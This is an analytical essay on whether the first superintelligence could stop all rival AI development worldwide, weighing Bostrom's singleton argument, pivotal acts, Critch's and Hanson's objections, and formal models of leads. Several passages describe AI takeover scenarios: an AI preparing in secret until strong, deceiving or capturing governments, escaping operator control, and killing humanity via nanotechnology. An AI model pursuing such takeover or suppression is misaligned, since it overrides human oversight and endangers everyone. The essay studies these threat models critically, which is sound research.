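# Could One AI System Stop All Rival AI Development Worldwide?

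## The claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. An old claim in AI theory is that the first superintelligence would use its lead to prevent anyone from building another, and so remain the only one. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology "could use its technological superiority to prevent other agencies from catching up". The idea has since appeared in policy writing. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Amadori, Behrens and colleagues surveyed expert opinion and called one view the "dominance doctrine". On that view, the leader could stop every other AI programme through threats or war, and its position would then be permanent.

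Bostrom wrote that an AI "could" suppress its rivals, and the stronger claim is that it would. The first question is whether it could, since an AI without that ability will not suppress its rivals whatever its goals are.

### Terms

Bostrom uses *singleton* to mean a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A machine dictator would qualify, but so would a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and that most people never noticed. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent colonies existed in space.

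A *decisive strategic advantage* is the means of reaching that position. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) sets a higher bar, requiring effective countermeasures against every possible move by an opponent. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sets a lower one: the actor must have the ability, and plausibly the political will, to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. By that test, dominance consists of suppressing rivals. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* cautions that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction, so an AI able to wreck a civilisation might still be unable to police it.

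*Suppression* here means preventing rival AI projects from reaching a dangerous level. If suppression fails, or nobody attempts it, the likely result is a *multipolar outcome*, in which several powerful AIs, or the states and firms that run them, coexist and none can dominate. This outcome may not be stable, and a singleton could still emerge later.

### What a rival project needs

To stop all rival AI development, a system would have to deny its rivals something they need. Building a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, requires specialised chips, electricity, data, algorithms and skilled people.

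Chips and electricity supply *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that training Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, developers first collect and clean huge amounts of text, images and other data. They then train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and afterwards refine it, which takes less compute but a lot of labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

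The data centres used for frontier AI are conspicuous. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, one of several that have held the size record, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Poleg's chart *Frontier training power draw* shows that a single frontier training run draws over 100 megawatts, roughly as much as a small city.

Knowledge is much easier to hide, and it survives the loss of a building. It also leaks, for example through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but that it speeds the spread of advanced abilities even when the stronger model's maker keeps it closed. A leader that keeps selling access to its AI therefore helps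 its rivals catch up. Developers can also spread training over several sites, so they depend less on any one of them.

### Six conditions

For one AI to stop all rival development, six things would have to be true:

1. It has a large enough lead over every rival.
2. It can find every rival project.
3. It can stop each project that it finds.
4. It can keep those projects stopped.
5. It survives the retaliation that its campaign provokes.
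6. It does not depend on the people and supply chains that it attacks.

Nobody knows how large a lead would be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the necessary level of intelligence among its open research questions. In an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), participants debated an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this too strict, since the team would only have to overpower a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that even a 1,000-fold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. But he accepted that a very fast jump in ability could be decisive, especially if it took most of the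 world by surprise. Both sides were estimating what it takes to win an economic or military contest, and sabotage may take much less.

Finding rival projects and stopping them are separate problems, but the method of stopping them affects how many an AI must find first. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities, which still work after rivals learn of them, from covert ones, which rivals could neutralise if they knew about them. The owner of a public capability may only have to threaten to use it, whereas a covert one has to be used, and the first use may give it away. An AI that relies on covert capabilities would therefore have to locate nearly all its targets before it struck any of them. This would be difficult, even with a good record of the largest sites. Epoch AI's survey *Largest AI Data Center*, which draws on satellite images and permits, probably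 misses few of the world's largest AI data centres, but the sites it lists hold only about 26% of the world's AI computing capacity.

Projects can also restart after being stopped. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. If a suppressor destroyed every big data centre and then stopped, rivals could replace them in about that time, provided chips were available.

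Rivals may attack before the campaign begins. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) argues that sole possession of a superintelligence would let a state fast-track all future military innovation, and that some leaders who saw this coming might take preventive action. The AI would then have to survive an attack while its lead was still growing.

The last condition concerns what the AI runs on. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) proposed a milestone that would satisfy it completely, the point at which a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra, who works at the evaluation group METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating the point in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, put the median at 50 years and the chance within 20 years below 10%. Lee argued that robots lack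 the dexterity and durability of human bodies, and that chip factories depend on know-how nobody has written down. Cotra replied that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, and that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this kind of work.

An AI could suppress its rivals well before reaching Cotra's milestone, as long as it left intact the parts of the economy that it used. But its rivals use many of the same parts, so an attack on a shared chip factory, for example, would reduce the chip supply of both the AI and its rivals.

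### How much suppression, and by whom

What the claim requires depends heavily on how far the AI means to go. It might seek only to *delay* its rivals by months or years. It might impose a *cap*, letting others develop AI only up to a chosen level of ability. Or it might enforce a *total permanent ban* on rival AI development. Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), writing that a leader with enough time might permanently prevent the launch of less desirable AI, or might prevent such AI from outcompeting better kinds after launch.

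To delay its rivals, the AI has to find only the few projects close behind it, and it doesn't have to keep them stopped. Delay may be enough if the AI uses the time to lengthen its lead and then repeats the attack.

Enforcing a cap requires continuous monitoring of the largest sites, which are few and visible. A ban covers every group that could train a capable model on modest equipment, and there are far more of those. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10²³ FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times higher than it projects. But a cap gets harder to enforce as hardware improves. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-scale training runs every month, whereas the original run took 90 to 100 days. As the compute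 for a given model becomes cheaper, more groups can afford it, so the work of enforcing a fixed cap approaches that of enforcing a ban.

Who the actor is matters as much. An AI acting alone has only the computer systems it can reach and the people it can hire, deceive or persuade. It might be able to corrupt a rival's training run, but it doesn't have the inspectors and physical force that a worldwide ban would require.

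An AI allied with a state gains soldiers, spies and a protected supply chain, but it loses anonymity, because the state's enemies know where to attack. Some proponents of this route hope to avoid war. Amadori and colleagues describe a plan in which a coalition of democracies stays ahead in AI and uses diplomatic pressure to bring others into a non-proliferation regime. It is also unclear whether the state would be using the AI or the reverse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* objects that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, which may make the strategy "fundamentally flawed". In Grace's reading group, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined an AI takeover that looks from outside like a world war between human factions. The AI serves as strategic adviser to one faction and is in charge at the end.

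An AI that has captured governments could enforce even a ban with ordinary police and customs officers, and the governments it controls would not retaliate. But it would have to capture every state that could rebuild the technology or strike back. If even one nuclear-armed state remained outside its control, the problem of retaliation would be as serious as before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also leaves open whether an AI could gain control of all these states through propaganda and persuasion.

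Actors also differ in what they are willing to do. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives the example of a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might consider it a winning weapon, while a democracy could never use it.

### Multiplying the conditions

If each of the six conditions has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent of one another, the chance that all six hold is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. So even if each condition is likely to hold, all six together may be unlikely to. At 90% each, the chance is 53%, and at 50% each, it is under 2%. An AI that only wants to delay rival projects doesn't need to meet the condition about keeping them stopped, which raises the 26% to 33%.

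Independence is doing most of the work in that sum, and it is a poor assumption here. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the first superintelligence has very high ability, in which case each condition holds with probability 99%, and an even chance that its ability is more modest, in which case each holds with probability 61%. Averaged over the two cases, every condition still stands at 80%. But the chance of all six is now

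½ × 0.99⁶ + ½ × 0.61⁶ ≈ 0.47 + 0.03 = 0.50,

nearly double the earlier answer. If all we know is that each condition has an 80% chance, the chance of all six could lie anywhere from zero to 80%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, calls the careless use of such products the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each 50%, and arrived at 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, the method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%. Trump's success in the early stages was evidence about his chances in the later ones. Yudkowsky adds that people overlook other routes to the same result and avoid assigning high probabilities, so a motivated sceptic can shrink any estimate by listing more stages.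 Jeff Kaufman, whose own multi-stage estimate Yudkowsky had criticised, replied that its probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. The arithmetic is sound if each probability assumes that the previous conditions hold, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities that way.

Very high ability would clearly help an AI extend its lead, find its rivals and break into their systems. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether it would also free the AI from needing human labour, so high ability may not be a shared cause of all six conditions. Some of the conditions also conflict. Secrecy lowers the risk of retaliation but limits how much force the AI can use, and wrecking the chip industry makes a ban last longer but cuts off the AI's own supply of chips.

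### Which evidence bears on which condition

All the evidence comes from a world without a superintelligence. It is strongest on physical facts, such as where the chips are and how long it takes to build a factory, and weakest on what a superintelligence might invent.

| Condition | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A large enough lead | Philosophical argument; formal models of races; measured gaps between developers | Whether gaps between human-run laboratories predict gaps once AI does the research |
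| Finding every project | Counts of chips and data centres; designs for monitoring compute | What an AI could learn by hacking or inference that inspectors cannot |
| Stopping each project | Past sabotage, strikes and export controls; the conduct of today's AI systems | How much more a far abler attacker would achieve |
| Keeping them stopped | Recovery times after past attacks; estimates of the physical means of enforcement | Whether an AI could enforce a ban with far fewer people and machines |
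| Surviving retaliation | Analysis of nuclear forces; government exercises; bargaining theory | Weapons that do not exist yet, and how leaders would act in a crisis without precedent |
| Independence from its targets | Data on chip supply chains; forecasts for robotics | How fast a superintelligence could build an industry of its own |

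## The argument that the first superintelligence would stop all others

Bostrom made the claim in only two sentences of a note, adding that the leader could hold others back "especially in technological areas essential for its security". He did not explain how large the lead would have to be or what the leader would do to its rivals. He did warn in the same note that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky if opponents still had significant powers.

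Bostrom also thought that what the note calls the singleton hypothesis, that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, was more likely true than not. But most of the reasons had little to do with a race between AIs. Human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and the trend might continue. Better surveillance would help a central authority, although cryptography might hinder it. A catastrophic war might persuade people to unite. A singleton formed in one of these ways would make the hypothesis true even if no AI had ever stopped another, so Bostrom was not estimating how likely it is that one AI would suppress its rivals.

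The longer argument is in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Chapter 5, as Grace summarised it, divides the matter into two questions: whether one AI project will gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. One project reaches superintelligence while every rival is still far behind.
2. The resulting AI acts as a single agent, or under a single controller.
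3. Its greater ability gives it the means to stop the others.
4. It chooses to use those means.
5. Nobody can later undo the result.

### The lead and the length of the takeoff

The leader's eventual advantage depends on its head start and on the length of the *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to *Superintelligence 6*, Grace's summary of the preceding chapter, Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. In the historical examples Bostrom considered, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. With a six-month lead, a project could finish a week-long takeoff before anyone else had begun one. If the takeoff took twenty years, several projects would be partway through it at the same time, with similar abilities,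 even if the leader had the same six-month lead.

Bostrom added that a follower might start its takeoff before the leader had finished and still end up far behind, if progress accelerates. Suppose that an AI's ability is proportional to 1/t, where t is the number of months left until growth becomes unlimited, and that the follower takes the same path one month later. The leader's ability is then (t + 1)/t times the follower's. The leader is 8% more able a year before its growth becomes unlimited, twice as able a month before, and about 31 times as able a day before. If ability instead grew exponentially, doubling every six months, the leader would stay about 12% ahead throughout.

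Amadori and colleagues describe a current version of the argument, which holds that once AI systems do most AI research, progress will compound exponentially and any gap can only grow, so even a small lead becomes insurmountable. But if leader and follower both grow exponentially at the same rate, the follower stays the same number of months and the same percentage behind, and only the absolute difference increases. The leader pulls away in relative terms only if growth is faster than exponential or the leader grows faster than the follower.

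Another difficulty, which Grace pointed out, is that a leader would probably not pull away until it had passed the *crossover* in Bostrom's model, the level beyond which most further improvement comes from the AI's own work. Until then, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

Followers also learn from leaders. Bostrom thought that even a project able to watch the leader closely might need months to change its approach. One member of the reading group asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own technology was losing, and that the code might suit different hardware. Such delays would matter a great deal in a fast takeoff but very little in a slow one.

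### A single agent with the means to act

A very capable AI may have no strategic advantage if it isn't a single actor. Grace noted that copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity while working for different owners with different aims. New technology usually spreads among different owners in this way. Christiano expected a small group with a technological lead to sell or lease what it had, since a technology is more useful when more people use it. Grace thought circumstances would probably make either selling or hoarding the obvious choice, and gave the example of writing. A lone inventor of writing could reasonably have thought it would speed up all later invention, but would probably still have been wrong to keep it secret in a bid for power.

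Chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* lists six abilities that would matter most in a struggle for power: improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic productivity. An AI with the first could use it to acquire the rest. In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI improves itself, prepares in secret, and acts openly only when it is strong enough not to need secrecy. This is a possible order of events, but the scenario does not establish how much of each ability the AI would need, and it depends on nobody discovering the preparations.

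### Why an AI might use an advantage that a state would not

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not use it to take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article that draws heavily on chapter 5, gives Bostrom's three reasons why an AI might behave differently.

Whether an AI would try to seize control depends partly on its attitude to risk. People are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and states rarely risk all their territory to gain a little more. An AI that valued resources in strict proportion to their amount would not be reluctant in this way. If it controlled 1% of the world's resources and had a 5% chance of seizing them all, trying would multiply its expected holdings by five, even if failure meant ruin. But an AI with modest goals that it could meet with what it already had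 would gain almost nothing by winning and could lose everything.

Fear of internal division can also keep a human group from seizing power. A movement with 60% support might be able to disenfranchise the other 40%, but its members have to worry that it will later split and some of them will become the victims. An AI whose parts all share the same goals wouldn't face this risk. This argument fails if copies of the AI have different owners or have acquired different goals.

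The third is that bombing Soviet cities would have killed enormous numbers of people. Dialogue Review describes a hypothetical state that could disarm every other country at the flip of a switch, without deaths or physical damage. Such a state would have much less reason to hold back. But the argument assumes that such a method exists, so it is not evidence that an AI would find one.

The three reasons apply best to an AI that makes its own decisions. The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues define it, assumes that a superintelligence will stay under its operators' control. If it does, cautious leaders and quarrelling factions will still decide whether to attack, and the only difference from 1945 is that they would lose little by attacking. There is therefore less reason to expect a willingness to suppress rivals if the AI is obedient than if it has escaped control.

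### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky came to the idea of suppression by asking what a well-meaning developer would have to do with the first powerful AI. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), Yudkowsky argues that suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the most powerful developers all refrain, weaker ones will gain that ability later. Building only a weak, safe AI would not stop them, so the leader must use its AI for a *pivotal act*, a very large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

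Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", the graphics processing units that developers use to train most AI. He uses it as a stand-in and does not recommend it. Microscopic machines would have to find chips all over a complicated world, and building an AI that could safely direct them would be needlessly hard. Yudkowsky considers the example a "mild overestimate" of the power that a real pivotal act would need, and he chose it partly because all known pivotal acts are politically unacceptable anyway.

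The same essay argues that no weak pivotal act exists. If people could stop all dangerous AI projects with modest tools, they could already do it without AI. An AI only slightly better than its makers would therefore not be enough. It also could not learn by trial and error, because people would notice the first failed attempt to burn all GPUs. Both points count against early suppression, since rivals would keep advancing while the leader waited to become strong enough.

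Some pivotal acts would leave rivals free to continue. The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, uses the term for actions that "upset the current gameboard" and greatly raise the chance of a good long-run outcome. One example is an AI that copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which would not require any rival to stop. The entry also lists preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily". A contributor to the online discussion *pivotal acts means something specific* objected that the concept pushes people towards heroic actions, which is mostly not how people make complex systems safer.

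An AI indifferent to human survival could end human AI research more simply, by killing everyone. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently powerful AI could do this after developing nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) and freeing itself from human infrastructure. It would then have no human research to monitor, and its only remaining rivals would be the AIs already running. But it would also have to do without human labour, and Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon any AI could do that.

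### From one act to permanent rule

People could replace burned GPUs because they would still have the designs and the skills. If the AI had also wrecked the chip factories, they could build new ones. To stop AI development permanently, the AI would therefore have to rule over people permanently rather than act once. It would have to keep preventing them from doing something that many of them badly wanted to do, and put down the resistance of those who had never agreed to the restriction.

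Chips are also a difficult target. Ordinary processors can do much of the same work as GPUs, so burning only GPUs would leave a lot of computing power intact. If machines stayed behind to search for forbidden chips, engineers could work out which features the machines detected and design chips that lacked those features. The AI might therefore have to destroy far more of the world's electronics, along with the businesses and supply chains that depend on them.

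Defenders of pivotal acts have two replies. The first is that the machines could remain in place and block any new cluster of networked GPUs, but defenders who say this concede that the AI would have to govern what people may build. The second is that the developer may need only a few years, to solve the remaining safety problems or extend its lead. Replacing the world's chips would take time, so this reply works for a delay but not for a permanent ban. Even for a delay, if the developer acted without its government's support, the police might arrest its staff and the government might take over its AI as soon as the attack began.

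### Critch's case against planning such an act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that a plan to stop all rivals does harm long before anyone carries it out. Critch's *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) considers a developer that plans to shut down all its competitors by hacking them, wrecking their hardware with tiny robots, running mass media campaigns against them or threatening them. Other organisations would distrust the developer, and new employees who questioned the plan would look like potential traitors. Staff who left would take knowledge of the plan with them. Competitors who heard of it would fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. Once the developer had a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use the AI before anyone could intervene.

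Critch also rejects the reasoning behind such plans. Their supporters argue that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version. They conclude that the first group should use its AI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the danger and agrees that somebody must deal with the other projects, but denies that the first group has to do it alone. Critch argues that the group could show influential outsiders what its AI can do, and that they would then help to bring in regulation. Critch even favours developing devices that could disable the hardware of a runaway AI, as long as AI developers are not the ones planning to build them. In the comments on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Critch told John Wentworth that it is a fallacy to judge the act without considering the effects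 of the intentions leading up to it.

In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch proposed that many states and companies could bring about the same result piece by piece. The example was an "AI immune system" made up of a far more secure internet and a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Another commenter argued that software that could recognise rogue AI would have to be so complex that a superhuman hacker could break into it.

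Yudkowsky's reply is good on enforcement, because sharing the work among many institutions does not reduce the number of computers that somebody has to monitor. Sharing does, however, increase the number of people who have agreed to the monitoring, which was Critch's main concern. Many of Critch's objections do not apply to an AI acting on its own, because it has no staff who could quarrel with it or leave with its secrets. But rivals who expected it to attack would still have reason to race or attack first.

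### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008 on whether a single AI might "foom", meaning rise very quickly from weakness to world dominance. Hanson argued that intelligence is an ability to do many mental tasks. A system that does well across these tasks needs thousands of good specialised parts, and no small project can invent them all. Innovators normally sell what they make, so every project builds on the work of many others. If better software speeds up the writing of software, it does so for rivals as well. A project that kept its advances secret would lose the income it needs to grow.

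The disagreement is partly about whether a few basic design ideas could make an enormous difference. Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher for nine years, wrote in a passage that Grace quotes, "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference", and found that getting many details right mattered much more. Yudkowsky's counterexample in *AGI Ruin* is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. So one general method can sometimes replace centuries of detailed knowledge. But Go has exact rules and a program can easily practise it, unlike most of what an AI would need to know to suppress its rivals.

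Hanson's conclusion has become a common view. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) paraphrased it as a forecast that growth will be continuous, that trade and theft will spread it among many projects, and that coalitions will form to counterbalance the leader. He then disputed this forecast with a model of how a lead might last. In Grace's reading group, Christiano thought that an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

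The objection is strongest against the scenario Hanson had in mind, in which a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources overtakes everyone else within weeks. A leader that already had a large share of the world's computing power and research talent would not have to improve on the rest of the world by nearly as much.

### Does every singleton suppress its rivals?

In *Paths to singleton* (2016), Benjamin Ross Hoffman tried to fit the rival arguments into one framework with three cases. A singleton may be infeasible or require too many resources, it may form even if nobody sets out to create one, or it may be feasible only with extraordinary effort. The outcome then depends on what the projects expect of each other. If even one believes that a singleton would be worth creating, the others have a reason to race against it in self-defence. They might instead combine to suppress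 the leader, if they can identify it early enough. If they try and fail, the leader may rush ahead and neglect safety.

One premise of Hoffman's framework is that any established singleton would have "adequate incentive and ability" to suppress the creation of similarly powerful agents. Hoffman infers that singletons are always stable and that only the fastest feasible path to one matters. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the framework, objected to the second inference, arguing that slower paths matter if nobody takes the fastest one or somebody blocks it.

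The premise that a singleton could suppress its rivals is true almost by definition, since Bostrom defined a singleton as an agency that can prevent threats to its supremacy. But the definition doesn't show that the first superintelligence would become a singleton, and an argument that takes this for granted assumes its conclusion. Bostrom was more cautious than Hoffman about stability, writing that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges.

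The claim about incentive follows from Hoffman's assumption that any advanced AI will act as though it has a fixed set of goals, and will gather resources and remove threats in order to achieve them. Cotton-Barratt pointed out that an AI's goals might include not seizing control of the world. And even an AI without such scruples would have to consider the price. It gains from attacking a rival only if

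p × L > C,

where L is what the AI would lose if the rival overthrew it, p is the amount by which an attack reduces the probability of that happening, and C is the cost of the attack, including retaliation. Against a distant rival p is small, so the AI may do better to wait. As the rival gets closer p rises, but so does C, because a stronger rival is harder to stop and can do more damage in return. The incentive to attack is most reliable when the attack is cheap.

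Suppression is also easier if the AI tolerates weak rivals. In Grace's reading group, one participant doubted that the first AI could be the only one, since a small AI might survive unnoticed in some niche for tens of thousands of years. Another, Sebastian Hagen, replied that the first AI could stay in power without being the only one, by tracking the others and interfering only when they became too powerful. This would cap rival development, but the AI would still have to find hidden projects before they became dangerous.

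We can show by argument alone that the claim is coherent. If takeoff is short compared with the AI's lead, the AI acts as one agent, and suppressing rivals would set back its goals less than tolerating them, then the first superintelligence has both the means and a reason to stop the others. This conclusion depends mostly on the first and third premises, and nobody can work out from definitions how likely they are to be true.

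## Formal models of whether a lead lasts

Technology projects are seldom decades ahead of their rivals. For the first superintelligence to stop all others, a short lead must either be enough or grow. Several researchers have built models of whether either is likely.

### Hoarded ideas

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a leader could win even without a sudden jump in ability. He assumed Christiano's forecast that the transition to advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He estimated that a lead of about 30 years would have let one country conquer the world at some point in the last 300 years. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he gave the Germany of 1939 roughly a 90% chance of beating the entire world of 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, he reasoned, the lead needed shrinks to between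 about four months and three years. He thought a one-year lead was normal for technology projects.

In his model, several projects make discoveries and either publish or hoard them. Each project can use its own hoard and everything anyone has published, so the project with the largest hoard has the most ideas to work with. If having more ideas speeds up discovery, its hoard also grows fastest. The leader can therefore stay ahead even if the other projects together discover far more, contrary to what critics of the idea had assumed.

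Hoarding discoveries is hard, though. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. Kokotajlo replied that a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project, and that people would leak secrets at about the same rate as now while research went 10 to 100 times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its bomb four years after the United States did. The leader also wouldn't have to sell its discoveries to survive, since investors and parent companies already support AI laboratories through years of losses. He put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even in a gradual takeoff, at 30% or more.

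Kokotajlo later decided that he had made a serious mistake in this argument by confusing the number of ideas that the leader has and the follower lacks with the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position. He compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp on to a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Similarly, if both projects hoard everything, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same.

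In practice, projects share most of their progress. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader makes 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from public work. The leader's lead in ideas can then grow while its lead in time shrinks. If the leader has 10 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 ideas a year, the lead is one year. If shared progress then speeds the follower up to 100 ideas a year while the leader's private stock doubles to 20, the lead falls to about ten weeks.

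One reader asked whether the lead in ideas might be what determines who can dominate, and Kokotajlo agreed that it might. But measuring the lead in ideas does not fix the original argument. Three years at ten times the old pace produce as many ideas as 30 years at the old pace, so to keep a three-year lead, a project has to hoard about ten times as many ideas as before. Kokotajlo judged this almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably be far enough ahead. On this view, a lead lasts if the leader produces a large share of all progress, and that share might rise steeply if the leader's own AI did the research.

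### Four gaps between two economies

The most detailed model of whether leads last is in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND. It compares a leading economic bloc with a following one over 20 years. A bloc has a *decisive economic advantage* when its early lead reinforces itself, so that the follower cannot feasibly restore the balance in time to matter.

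Sytsma tracks four gaps between the blocs: in the quality of their AI technology (x), in how widely they deploy it (z), in hardware such as chips and data centres (h), and in all other capital. Together, the gaps in technology, deployment and capital determine the gap in income (y). All are in logarithms, so a constant gap means a constant ratio. Once any initial head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the first three change each year as follows:

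change in x = λx·x + β·z

change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

change in h = λh·h + μ·y

Each λ is the effect of a gap on its own growth. It is negative if copying and competition close the gap, and a value of −0.14 would halve the gap in about five years. If λ is positive, the gap grows faster as it gets larger. The other parameters describe how the gaps affect one another. Developers learn how to improve their AI when it is used more widely (β), better AI gets wider use (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

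These links can keep a lead growing even when every λ is negative. With plentiful hardware, the gaps widen if

βρ > λx × λz.

The left side is the strength of what Sytsma calls a flywheel, a loop in which use improves the technology and better technology increases use. The right side is the strength of the forces that close the two gaps. If the flywheel is stronger than those forces, any lead grows, however small.

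When hardware is scarce, a bloc cannot deploy more AI than its chips can run, so the loop has to pass through income and investment. The condition becomes

βμ > λx × (λh + μ).

A shortage of chips slows the leader, but the leader can also afford to buy enough chips to end its shortage sooner than the follower can. The fourth gap, in other capital, mostly affects timing. If investment responds slowly, a technological lead takes longer to produce income, and the follower has longer to catch up. But when hardware is plentiful, slow investment cannot stop a divergence that the first condition has started.

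Sytsma illustrates the model with four scenarios. Putting their values into the two conditions gives these results:

| Scenario | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λx × λz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx × (λh + μ) | Gap after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Close to none |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | Persistent but limited |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | Extreme |
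| Intelligence explosion | 0.01 > −0.01 | 0.015 > 0.005 | Extreme |

In the scaling wall, followers copy quickly and the leader learns little from deployment, so the blocs return to parity. The stable gap passes the first test but fails the second, so the lead grows until the leader runs short of hardware, then shrinks. At the rates Sytsma chose, the lead takes about 32 years to halve, so it would be hard to tell from a permanent one over a 20-year period.

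The development flywheel passes both tests, even though each gap would halve in three and a half years on its own. The gaps double about once a year when chips are plentiful and about every four and a half years when chips are scarce. But this scenario depends on β and ρ being 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Sytsma acknowledges that nobody has evidence for the value of either. In the intelligence explosion scenario, λx is positive, so the technology gap would widen even if the leader learned nothing from deployment.

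### What drives the simulation results

Sytsma then ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. Across these eight settings, 20% to 24% of runs converged. In 39% to 62%, the leader became a hundred times richer than the follower within 20 years, which requires its income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. The remaining runs diverged more slowly, and the leader ended them about 30% richer on average. A longer head start made hundredfold gaps more common but hardly changed the share of runs that converged.

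Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had an intelligence explosion, which Sytsma defines as a positive λx. Nearly all the others reached it through the loop between income and hardware, and only two of the 4,000 runs did so through the flywheel alone.

These percentages depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for λx. The values are spread evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of draws assume that technological leads reinforce themselves, and every one of those runs diverges. The published totals imply that about 78% of the runs with a positive λx reached a hundredfold gap, against about 5% of the runs with a negative one. Someone who thinks a positive λx is only 25% likely should therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 24% of the time, rather than the 51% in the simulations. Sytsma presents the results as a map of possible regimes, not as a forecast, so the headline percentages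 should not be read as probabilities.

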